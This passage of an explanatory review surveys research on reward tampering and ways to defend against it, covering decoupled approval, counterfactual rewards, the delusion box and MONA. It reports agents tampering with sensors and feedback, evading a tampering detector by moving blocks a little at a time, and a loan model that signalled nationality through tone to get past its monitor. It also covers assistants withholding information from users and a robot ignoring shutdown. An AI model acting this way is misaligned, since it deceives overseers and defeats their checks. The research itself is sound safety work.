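| Ant | Hard footfalls at high speed trigger a bonus from a faulty sensor |
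| HalfCheetah | Running with the front close to the ground triggers a similar bonus |

Only some of these are clear cases of tampering. The switch in Rocks and Diamonds changes the reward function, and the bucket falsifies that function's input, but the shortcut in Absent Supervisor is gaming.

Without the check, the algorithms learned to exploit the unintended rewards. In the gridworlds, the algorithm was DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and it learned to use the switch in Rocks and Diamonds. Q-learning's tendency to ignore interruptions therefore didn't protect it from tampering. With the check, the algorithms' final performance on the intended reward was comparable to the Oracle's in all seven environments. The agents also kept improving after their initial training, and in the robot tasks they did much better than a policy that had stopped learning.

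A more common defense penalizes an agent for straying too far from a trusted policy. In Rocks and Diamonds, Opryshko and colleagues looked for a penalty that would rank the Oracle's policy above both the trusted policy and the hacking one. They found none in any of the ten runs, because a penalty strong enough to rule out the hacking policy also ruled out the Oracle's.

They also tried a simpler method, which freezes the reward model after the initial training and lets the agent learn from its predictions instead of the observed rewards. This matched the Oracle in five of the seven environments, so much of the benefit may come from not updating the reward model on suspicious rewards. But in Absent Supervisor, nine of the ten runs did worse than the Oracle's worst run. In one run of the Ant task, the agent exploited errors in the frozen model. The predicted return rose far above anything achievable,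 while the agent's true performance collapsed.

In Tomato Watering, the check worked only because the researchers gave it a simulator that tracked the real state of the tomatoes. If the simulator had predicted only what the agent would see, it would have shown every tomato as watered once the agent used the bucket. The current reward model would have scored this highly, so using the bucket would have passed the check. Judging by the current reward function doesn't help if the function receives false information, so the method needs a source of information that the bucket can't affect. The main experiments in the other six environments also used the true dynamics for scoring, but a learned simulator worked just as well in Box Moving, where the researchers tried one.

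### Why the method needs data without hacks

The agent has to start with experiences that contain no hacking. The reward model learns from observed rewards, so if the initial data in Rocks and Diamonds included flipping the switch, the model would learn that rocks are worth 10 points afterward, and flipping the switch would pass the check. When Opryshko and colleagues skipped the initial training in Box Moving, the check made no difference. With 300 steps of initial training, the agent avoided the hack in every run.

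For the gridworlds, they obtained the initial data from safe versions built without the bucket, the switch or the other opportunities to hack. This requires designers to know in advance what to remove. For the robot tasks, they obtained it by letting the robot move at random, which was very unlikely to trigger the unintended rewards. This works only for hacks that are hard to find by chance.

Because the initial data contains no tampering, it doesn't teach the model that tampering is good, but it can't show that tampering is bad either. The model's predictions about tampering therefore depend on how it generalizes. In Absent Supervisor, the supervisor was always present in the initial data, so the model learned to penalize the shortcut. It happened to apply the same penalty when the supervisor was away, as the designers wanted.

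That generalization was fragile. When the researchers increased the number of supervisors from one to ten, the check detected hacking less consistently, although the change was purely visual. The networks had not seen such grids before, and their reward predictions became much less accurate. The check also became less reliable when the researchers removed two walls after the initial training.

The method can't correct a flaw in the initial data, either. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's boat race. If the reward model learns early on to value the points along the way, the check will accept experiences that teach the agent to keep circling.

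## Can the agent's influence over what it learns to want be removed?

An agent that judges the future by its current reward function keeps its current objective, even if it is the wrong one. Designers who aren't sure they have specified the right objective could instead build an agent that expects to learn it and treats rewards, corrections and instructions as evidence of what the designers want. Such an agent has no general reason to resist correction, but it may be able to choose which evidence it gets, and therefore which objective it learns.

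### A learner that picks its own objective

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who chooses a career by asking one parent. The answer, "banker" or "doctor", becomes the child's objective. Banking rewards are easier to get, so the child can expect 10 points with the banker objective and 1 with the doctor objective. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it asks its mother and learns nothing about which career is right.

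Now suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 point under either objective. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point it would get by asking the father. Judged by either objective alone, asking her earns a point less than asking him, so the child gives up reward under both objectives to influence which one it learns.

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that limit this. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy can't change the average reward function it should expect to learn. The average is

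sum over histories h of P(h | policy) × (average reward function learned from h)

and it must be the same for every policy, from any point in the history onward.

*Uninfluenceable* learning is stricter. Some fact about the world must determine the reward function, or at least its probabilities, and the agent's history can only provide evidence about that fact:

P(reward function | h) = sum over worlds w of P(reward function | w) × P(w | h)

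Whether the child's learning has these properties depends on what it believes about its parents.

| What the child believes | Unriggable | Uninfluenceable |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin flip | Yes | No |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | No |

If the parents' answers are independent, the child has an even chance of either career whichever parent it asks, so it can't make banking more likely by choosing whom to ask. But in a world where the parents disagree, its career still depends on whom it asks, and no fact about that world determines which career it gets.

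An unriggable process can still have bad results. In another of the paper's examples, a coin flip decides which side an agent plays in a chess game, and the agent gets a reward if that side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. The process is still unriggable, because each side's victory has a 50 percent chance of becoming the objective whether or not the agent makes the swap. But the agent does make it, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

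Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, any unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one. But the equivalent process may assign objectives that nobody had in mind. In the example of the parents who answer independently, if both would say "banker", the equivalent process gives the child 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

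Another theorem links rigging to losses like the child's wasted point. An optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse by every objective it might learn. If the process is riggable, some relabeling of the reward functions would make the optimal agent choose such a policy.

The researchers trained agents by Q-learning in a grid version of the example. Money and a stethoscope lie one square from the start, on opposite sides. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks nobody weights the two careers equally. A second agent pursues whatever career the mother would name if asked. The table shows both agents' scores, based on the mother's answer.

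| Parents' answers | Ordinary learner | Score | Second agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| Independent coin flips | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
| Agree, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

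In the second row, the ordinary learner can predict that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids asking. It scores 4.9 by its own half-and-half objective. In the first row, it walks to its mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because only hearing the answer changes its objective.

### Learning the intended objective directly

The simplest uninfluenceable design, which Everitt and Hutter call *direct learning*, makes the intended reward function the agent's objective and treats everything the user does as evidence about it. One example is *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a person and a robot share one reward function but only the person knows what it is.

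In their notation, the robot can't change the intended setting Θ\*, and it can't plan to push its beliefs about Θ\* in a chosen direction. Suppose a robot in the grid with rocks and diamonds thinks the user is equally likely to want either, and that the user will correctly report which one 90 percent of the time. After hearing the report, the robot will give diamonds a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances of each, so the average is still 0.5. If the robot forced the user to say "rocks", it would know that it had learned nothing from the answer, and its belief would stay at 0.5.

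Hearing an honest report is still useful, because the robot can then choose the right objects 90 percent of the time instead of half the time. Everitt and Hutter show that getting more informative data about the intended reward function is the only instrumental goal a direct learner can have for the user's data, under three assumptions:

- The data affects the world only through the agent's actions.
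- The data carries no information about how the world works, apart from the intended reward function.
- The rewards don't depend on the data itself.

In the gridworld, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers the diamond. If the grid also contained an untrustworthy source, the agent would not update on data from that source.

An agent that wants more information has a reason to ask before acting, which is often good. But Everitt and Hutter warn that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user to get that information. The theorems about uninfluenceable learning don't rule this out, because they concern which objective the agent learns, not how it gets the evidence.

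Even an assistant that shares its user's goals may have reason to hide information from them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) defines interference as an action that gives the user less information than another action with otherwise identical effects. It proves that interference can be the assistant's best way to learn the user's preferences if the user picks whatever has the best immediate outcome. For example, an assistant may want to know whether a user prefers fast or reliable software. If it shows that only the fast program will run on the user's computer, the user will pick that program whichever quality they prefer. Hiding this information lets the user's choice reveal their preference.

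This incentive disappears if the person plays optimally or has a channel for telling the assistant what they want. Two other incentives to interfere don't depend on learning the person's preferences. The assistant may interfere to pass on its private information, or to simplify a choice for a person who makes more mistakes when given all the facts. Emmons and colleagues call this "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though users of real systems rarely know that policy.

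### Asking what the reward function would have been

The second agent in the career grid used a *counterfactual reward function*, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with the example of an envelope. If an agent must maximize whatever reward someone will write in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the reward itself. If it must instead maximize what someone would have written if nobody had turned the agent on, writing its own message accomplishes nothing, because that message isn't evidence of what the envelope would have contained.

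More generally, the designers choose a fixed safe policy, which nobody optimizes for reward. The agent then does the following:

1. It predicts what would have happened if it had followed the safe policy from the start.
2. It works out which reward function the learning process would have produced in that case.
3. It chooses its real actions to score well by that function.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that this makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The agent's real actions affect the outcome but not the function it uses to score that outcome.

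Everitt and Hutter analyze the same design, assuming, as they did for current-reward-function optimization, that the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based. Under these assumptions, the only instrumental goal the agent can have for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. In the gridworld, the safe policy walks to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections predicts that following this policy would have produced a reward function that rewards diamonds, so it gathers the diamond without needing to visit the user itself.

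In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter point out that the agent can't use its real experience to ask for the information it needs, so it depends on the safe policy being one that would have led to relevant feedback. The agent may also ignore real corrections. Suppose the safe policy is to stand still, and the real robot knocks over a vase while cleaning. The user adds a penalty for broken vases, but wouldn't have thought to do so if the robot had stood still. The counterfactual reward function therefore contains no such penalty.

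Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to settle a great deal in advance, even what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Everitt and Hutter suggest a compromise in which the agent ignores the possibility that someone will change its learning process, and so has no reason to prevent such a change. If the learning goes wrong, the user can switch to a process that always returns the current reward function.

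### Forbidding actions that would predictably change beliefs

Another approach, *value reinforcement learning*, keeps the ordinary reward signal but limits what the agent may do. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes an agent that uses its observed reward as evidence about an unknown utility function u, which scores states of the world. The agent maximizes expected utility according to the beliefs it will have after seeing the reward.

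By itself, this achieves nothing. Everitt and Hutter show that the agent values every action exactly as a reward maximizer would, because it expects to believe whatever its reward tells it. They therefore allow an action only if two predictions agree for every state s it could lead to and every reward r:

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

Here B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s, and C(r | s) is the probability, under the agent's current beliefs about u, that r is the true utility of s. When the sensor works, the two should be equal. When the agent has set its sensor to always read 1, B(1 | s) is 1 but C(1 | s) is usually lower.

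In the chess example, the agent assigns probability 2/3 to the correct utility function, which scores a loss at −1, and 1/3 to a wrong one, which scores a loss at 1. Both score a neutral position at 0.

| Action | Reward the agent expects to observe | Value | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Lose, honest sensor | −1 with probability 2/3, otherwise 1 | −1/3 | Yes |
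| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

Without the constraint, the agent loses on purpose and tampers with its sensor. The false reading would convince it that losing was the goal all along. With the constraint, it aims for the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter prove that the value of any allowed action a reduces to

sum over states s and utility functions u of B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

The observed reward no longer appears in the agent's objective, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it. The agent can still learn, because the constraint only rules out changes in belief that the agent can predict on average. For example, you learn that there is milk in a fridge by seeing it, not from the act of opening the door.

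The researchers also ran a small simulation with 20 states, ten candidate utility functions and four sensor settings: honest, inverted, stuck at the worst reading or stuck at the best. A reward maximizer always chose the sensor stuck at the best reading. In most configurations of the simulation, the constrained agent was allowed only states with an honest sensor.

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and it assumes that B and C agree in every state where the sensor is accurate. To meet this assumption, the designers need some states in which they are sure the sensor is accurate. Two well-chosen states were enough in the simulation. Everitt and Hutter later noted that a constraint of this kind sometimes rules out every action, for instance if the agent can perfectly predict what its reward learner will infer.

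The constraint also depends on the agent's predictions about tampering. Suppose the agent assigns 5 percent probability to a tampering-extended objective that scores a stuck sensor at 1, while the intended objective scores it at 0. If the agent knows that the sensor will read 1, then B is 1 and C is 0.05, so the constraint forbids tampering. But an agent that has never tampered may be unsure what the sensor would read. If it assigns 5 percent probability to a reading of 1 and 95 percent to a reading of 0, B and C agree and the constraint allows tampering.

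### Who supplies the link between feedback and purpose?

A direct learner needs a *likelihood*, which gives the probability of each piece of feedback under each objective the designers might have. Everitt and Hutter explain that the agent can't learn the likelihood from its data, because it never observes the intended reward function or the intended rewards and so has nothing to compare the feedback with. The designers have to supply it.

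Here the ambiguity about tampering returns. Take the cleaning robot that gives the intended objective a probability of 95 percent and the tampering-extended one 5 percent, and consider two likelihoods:

- By the first, the reward always reflects what the designers want, even after the robot has edited its scoring program.
- By the second, the reward reflects what the designers want only as long as the program is intact. An edited program returns 10 whatever they want.

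The two likelihoods assign the same probability to every reward in a record without tampering, so no such record can show which is right. But if the robot edits the program and receives a reward of 10 in a dirty office, the first likelihood raises its probability that the designers value tampering to about 98 percent, as in the earlier example, while the second leaves it at 5 percent.

Both robots count as uninfluenceable learners. Armstrong and colleagues define the property relative to the agent's beliefs about the world, and the first robot believes that its rewards reveal a fixed fact about the designers. It therefore doesn't expect the edit to push its beliefs in either direction, but the edit always pushes them the same way. So the property rules out deliberate rigging as the agent understands it, but an agent with false beliefs about its reward process can still mislead itself.

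A wrong likelihood can also make an agent dismiss true corrections. Suppose the robot is 90 percent sure that the papers on the floor are trash, and an engineer tells it to leave them alone. If the robot's likelihood makes this instruction nine times as probable when the papers matter as when they are trash, its confidence that they are trash falls to 50 percent. If the robot instead assumes that the engineer's instructions are random, its confidence stays at 90 percent however many corrections it receives. That would be sensible if the instructions were random, but the robot can't find out whether they are from the instructions alone.

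One popular likelihood assumes that people are approximately rational, so they choose better actions more often. Everitt and Hutter object that this doesn't describe feedback the agent has tampered with, which need not look like anyone's rational choice. Even for honest feedback, the assumption has to cover more than the action the robot observes. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), what a robot learns from one human action depends on the person's entire policy, including what they would have done in other circumstances.

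*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much harm a plausible likelihood can do. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste, or she may dislike it and want to be healthy. A common method of learning rewards from human choices assumes that people compare only the rewards within the two options they see. The paper proves that if people also consider what each option leads to later, then with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the method learns the long-term value of each state instead of the reward.

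In their example, an agent must pass through an unpleasant state, worth −1, to reach a very good one it can visit only rarely. People value the unpleasant state because it leads to the good one. The agent learns to stay in the unpleasant state forever, which is the worst possible outcome. More data of the same kind would not help, because the error is in how the method interprets the choices.

Errors elsewhere in the model have similar effects. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10 percent of games, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot believes the bad outcome is worth 54. It then takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, and ignores an instruction to shut down. The person therefore loses 50 points in 5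 percent of games, an average loss of 2.5 points per game, which is more than they could gain in any one game.

Shutdown code that the robot can't override restores an average gain of 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid the situation in which the button works. Carey adds that a wrong prior causes the same problems as the wrong sign. Positive results about shutdown also need strong assumptions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a cooperative inverse reinforcement learner respects shutdown requests if, among other conditions, the person never asks for a needless shutdown and the robot knows everything the person has observed.

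The counterfactual design avoids some of this, because the agent can learn from experience how its reward function changes in response to events, without knowing what the changes indicate about anyone's purpose. Everitt and Hutter require only that this process work the same way in the real world and the imagined one. But the resulting function may still score camera images, and it would then reward a photograph of a clean floor as if the floor were clean.

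### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau studied this kind of deception with their delusion box. At each step, the agent can give the box a program that converts the real observation into the one the agent receives. They considered four idealized agents with different aims.

| Agent | What it tries to do | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing | Get high rewards | Sets its reward to the maximum |
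| Goal-seeking | Reach a goal, defined by its observations, as soon as possible | Produces the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Predict its next observation correctly | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Rule out as many theories of the world as possible | Mostly leaves it alone |

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal to hijack, but even a small chance that the box exists can lead it to fake its observations. Its score halves with every step it takes. If it could reach its goal honestly in five steps, or use the box to fake the final observation in one, it would choose the box whenever it believed the probability that the box exists was above 1/16.

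The knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly because it already knows what its own program will show, so the box teaches it nothing about the world outside. Ring and Orseau argue for these results informally, and their argument about this agent assumes it already knows its environment. The agent is also of limited use to someone who wants a clean office, because it wants to learn about the mess rather than remove it.

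In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) replies that designers should define utility on the agent's model of the world rather than on its observations. An agent that knows it has glued a photograph over its camera still has a model in which the floor is dirty. Hibbard compares this with his own reasons for not taking methamphetamine. He predicts that the drug would make him stop caring about his health and family, and he judges that future by what he cares about now.

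This requires an accurate model. Hibbard answers that an agent with an inaccurate one would have simpler problems than self-delusion, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. This is true of gross errors, but a model could predict every camera image perfectly and still not represent the floor behind the photograph, if nothing the agent will ever see depends on that floor.

### Rewarding histories and beliefs

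Everitt and Hutter analyze two ways to give the reward function more than the latest observation. They use a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid in which the agent sees only four nearby tiles and is rewarded based on how many diamonds it last saw in the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. A reward maximizer fills its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area.

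A *history-based* reward function scores the entire sequence of actions and observations, so it can penalize a robot that picked up a photograph, walked to the camera and then saw a spotless floor. Everitt and Hutter show that some history-based reward function avoids input tampering whenever a deterministic policy reliably performs the task. The function gives reward only while the agent follows that policy. In the gridworld, it rewards the agent for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping.

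This is nearly useless as a practical method, because designers who knew the right policy could just program it. Designers want a function that identifies success however the agent achieves it, and the proof doesn't show how to find one. A history-based function also doesn't prevent the agent from replacing it.

A *belief-based* reward function, which follows Hibbard's suggestion, scores the agent's *belief state*, the summary of its history that it uses to predict what will happen next. If the robot believes there is a 98 percent chance that the floor behind the photograph is dirty, it gets almost no reward for the photograph. The belief state can't contain more information than the history, but it is shorter and includes everything the agent uses to plan.

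The design works only under several conditions:

- **The agent has no reason to change its predictive model.** One model might write 90 percent confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). Switching models could then turn a low reward into a high one. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent that plans as if its model will never change has no incentive to change it, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.
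- **Observations sometimes reveal whether the agent has done the task.** Otherwise the agent can't know, and a model trained to predict observations has no reason to keep track of it. The gridworld meets this condition because the agent first sees the real diamond, and can clear the fakes from its view later.
- **The reward function reads the beliefs correctly.** If it doesn't, the agent can earn reward by getting into belief states that the function misinterprets.

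The last condition brings back the original problem, this time within the robot's belief state. Suppose one number in that state is the probability that the floor is clean, and another is the probability that the camera will show a clean floor. The designers don't know which is which, so they train the reward function on examples of clean and dirty offices. As long as the camera works, the two numbers rise and fall together, and a function that reads either one fits every example. After the robot glues up its photograph, the first number might be 0.02 and the second 0.99.

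## Can feedback be arranged so that tampering earns nothing in training?

Designers can change where an agent's feedback comes from instead of changing how the agent interprets it. If an action can't affect its own evaluation, tampering may still raise the numbers the agent receives, but training doesn't credit the tampering for the increase.

### Judging a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent finds out the reward for a state only by being in it. If that state breaks the reward sensor, the agent's only evidence about the state is false. *Decoupled feedback* lets the agent learn about a state while in a different state. For example, the house robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower could ask a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower.

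Everitt and colleagues worked out when this is enough to overcome corrupt rewards. At each step of their model, the agent receives a report on the reward for a randomly chosen state, though the report may be blank. Whether a report is false depends on where the agent is. Let q be the largest number of states in which the agent could receive false reports. If the agent can travel between any two states, it can learn the intended reward for all of them, provided that each state meets one of two conditions:

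- The agent can receive reports on it in at least one state that the designers have made safe.
- The agent can receive reports on it in more than 2q states.

Suppose the robot moves between a kitchen, a hallway and a shower, and only the kitchen has an intended reward of 1. The robot knows that at most one of these places gives false reports, but not which one.

| Where the robot is | Report on the kitchen | Report on the hallway | Report on the shower |
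|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hallway | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The robot takes a majority vote in each column and gets 1, 0 and 0, which are the intended rewards. Three places are enough because at most one report in each column is false, so the two true ones outvote it. With only two places, a true report and a false one could disagree, and the robot couldn't tell which was true. An ordinary learner would see only each place's report on itself (1, 0 and 1), and would rate the shower as highly as the kitchen.

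With feedback like this, the average regret of an agent that treats rewards as evidence about the intended reward falls toward zero over time. Without decoupling, it could come close to the maximum. The fall may take a very long time, because in the proof the agent moves at random until it has received every report in every state. For 100 states, four actions and journeys of up to ten steps, the proof's bound on the expected time is over 10¹⁹ steps.

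Everitt and colleagues think feedback from stories and from a supervisor could realistically meet the conditions. Stories can describe almost any state and reach the agent in many places, and a supervisor can evaluate any situation while the agent is back in the lab.

Decoupled feedback can also provide evidence against tampering-extended objectives. The argument that observed rewards can't rule them out assumed that each reward concerned what the agent had actually done, so a record without tampering contained no rewards for tampering. With decoupled feedback, a supervisor can give "rewrite the scoring program" a low rating while the program is still intact. The intended objective predicts this rating and the tampering-extended one doesn't, so the rating shifts the odds toward the intended objective. As with staged examples of tampering, this helps only with acts that somebody thinks to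 ask about.

The majority vote also fails if false reports spread. The robot carries its scoring program with it, so if that program is rewritten, the robot could receive the same false reports in the kitchen, the hallway and the shower.

### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a practical training method. It uses *approval*, a rating that a supervisor gives an action after considering its long-term consequences. Because the rating already accounts for those consequences, the algorithm looks only for the highest-rated action in each state.

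A slow version would have the agent describe each action to a supervisor and wait for a rating before acting. The rating would then arrive before the action could interfere with it. *Decoupled approval* achieves a similar effect without the wait:

1. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy.
2. It carries out the first action and asks about the second.
3. The supervisor rates the second action, but the first may distort the rating on its way to the agent.
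4. The algorithm uses the rating it receives to make the second action more or less probable.

Suppose cleaning deserves a rating of 1 and tampering a rating of 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating reaches the agent next. The agent currently tampers 10 percent of the time. If it asked about the action it had taken, it would receive 1 for cleaning and 10 for tampering, and training would favor tampering. Drawing the two actions separately gives these ratings:

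| What the agent does | Rating when it asks about cleaning | Rating when it asks about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans (90%) | 1 | 0 |
| Tampers (10%) | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

Tampering raises both averages by 1, so cleaning keeps its lead. If tampering instead replaced every rating with 10, the lead would shrink to 0.9.

Uesato and colleagues prove the general result for tampering that adds the same amount c to every rating, whatever the agent asks about. A policy-gradient algorithm changes the network's weights in proportion to

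(approval of k + c) × ∇ log π(k)

Here k is the action the agent asks about, π(k) is its probability under the current policy, and ∇ log π(k) is the direction of change that makes k more probable. Since the agent draws k independently of the action it takes, k carries no information about c. The average update is therefore

average of [approval of k × ∇ log π(k)] + average c × average of ∇ log π(k)

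The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. The remaining term is the average update the algorithm would have made without tampering.

The action the agent takes and the action it asks about are independent only given the current policy. This matters for Q-learning because it combines ratings from many steps, and the policy changes between them. When the policy favors tampering, the agent tampers more and asks about tampering more, so a larger share of the inflated ratings goes to tampering. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to ratings of actions the agent rarely asks about.

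In a tiny test world with one good action and one that inflated the ratings, the algorithm with the correction preferred the good action more than 80 percent of the time in 98 of 100 runs. Without the correction, that happened in 15 runs, and it never happened when the agent asked about the action it had just taken.

### Feedback the agent can push around

Uesato and colleagues also tested decoupled approval in REALab, the simulated world in which two movable blocks store the feedback. Moving one block changes only the next reading, but moving the other changes all later readings. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor, and collecting this apple ends the episode.

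A neural network trained with secure rewards played the supervisor, and it made no attempt to penalize tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. These were the results in 2020:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
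| Q-learning from approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning from decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradients from approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradients from decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent rate is probably how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The policy-gradient agent with decoupled approval disturbed them no more often.

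The penalty failed even though the detector had caught every case of tampering in a test on a separate agent. An agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

Agents trained on approval without decoupling tampered when an opportunity arose but didn't seek one out. They collected apples until their route brought them close to a block, then moved the block to raise their rating.

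These experiments are small by today's standards, and most of the agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than a person could rate. REALab also makes the problem easier because, as Kumar and colleagues note, the blocks can shift all feedback by a constant amount but can't permanently raise it only for particular actions.

That second kind of tampering threatens decoupled approval. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if it raises its own ratings specifically. Suppose tampering persuades the supervisor that tampering is good, and so adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, the average rating for tampering is 10p, while cleaning still gets 1. Training then favors cleaning only while p is below 10 percent. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the method may still work if such actions are rare enough. But if the supervisor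 stays persuaded, a single success is enough to make training favor tampering, because every later rating of tampering will be 10.

Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend REALab as a one-sided test. Developers should be very wary of using a method in the real world if it fails in REALab, but one that succeeds could still fail elsewhere.

### One-step training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, brought approval to language models at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with

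reward now + all later rewards

while MONA credits it with

reward now + approval now

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later. The overseer can look far ahead, but what actually happens later doesn't affect the credit the action receives.

MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which the agent needs at least two steps, none of which achieves anything alone. Suppose a robot can block a camera now to score twice later. Ordinary training credits the blocking with the extra score, while MONA credits it only as much as an overseer approves of that step. The overseer doesn't have to recognize the plan as tampering, as long as blocking the camera doesn't look useful.

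Farquhar and colleagues express this with a causal influence diagram. An action can still affect later states and rewards, but those rewards are no longer utility nodes for that action. The agent therefore has an incentive to control the current state, the immediate reward and the approval its action receives, but not later states or rewards.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two language-model environments, both methods received the same feedback, so the difference in their results came from how far back training passed credit for rewards to earlier actions.

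| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then the program | Writes trivial tests and code that fails better ones | Earns less measured reward but writes better code |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan | Hints at nationality through the tone of the summary | Decides without using nationality |
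| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes | Pushes in one box |

The first two tasks used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. In the loan data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning came to describe the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without information about nationality.

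The camera task, a small gridworld called Camera Dropbox, is the only clear case of tampering. Blocking the camera is input tampering, because the camera then shows no box entering the hole. The loan model got around its monitor without altering it, which is gaming. The trivial tests are harder to classify, because the designers asked the model to write part of its own reward function.

### What the overseer has to foresee

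The drawback of MONA's protection is that the agent has no reason to learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In its second game against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo made a move (move 37) that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would probably not have found it.

How much performance an agent gives up under MONA depends on the approval it receives. MONA provably finds the best possible policy if the approval equals the total reward that an optimal policy would go on to earn. If the approval equals what a human expert would go on to earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

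MONA's developers judged in January 2025 that the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and they recommended better monitoring first. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face a year and a half later.

The approval also has to be a prediction, not a measurement of what the action led to. Farquhar and colleagues tested measured approval in the loan task by letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and using the result as approval for the summary. The model again learned to signal nationality through its tone, and the frozen copy responded to the signal. A prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it was good.

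In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy that already behaved as intended, which designers won't usually have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with approval learned from examples. One classifier scored how likely an action was to be part of intended behavior, another scored how likely it was to be part of a hack, and the approval was the first score minus the second.

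| Training | Hacks | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released, and the third from Heath's small pilot. The best run with learned approval had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that usually fails at the task also has little opportunity to block the camera and score twice. Heath points out that longer training could either improve performance or bring back the hacking.

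### Tampering that still pays

An agent trained with MONA can still gain from tampering that raises its reward within a single step. How much it can do in a step depends on how the designers divide up the task. If a language model can run a script in one step, the script could rewrite the grader before it scores that step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. Uesato and colleagues had a similar concern about high-level actions, since a single instruction can set off a long series of smaller actions.

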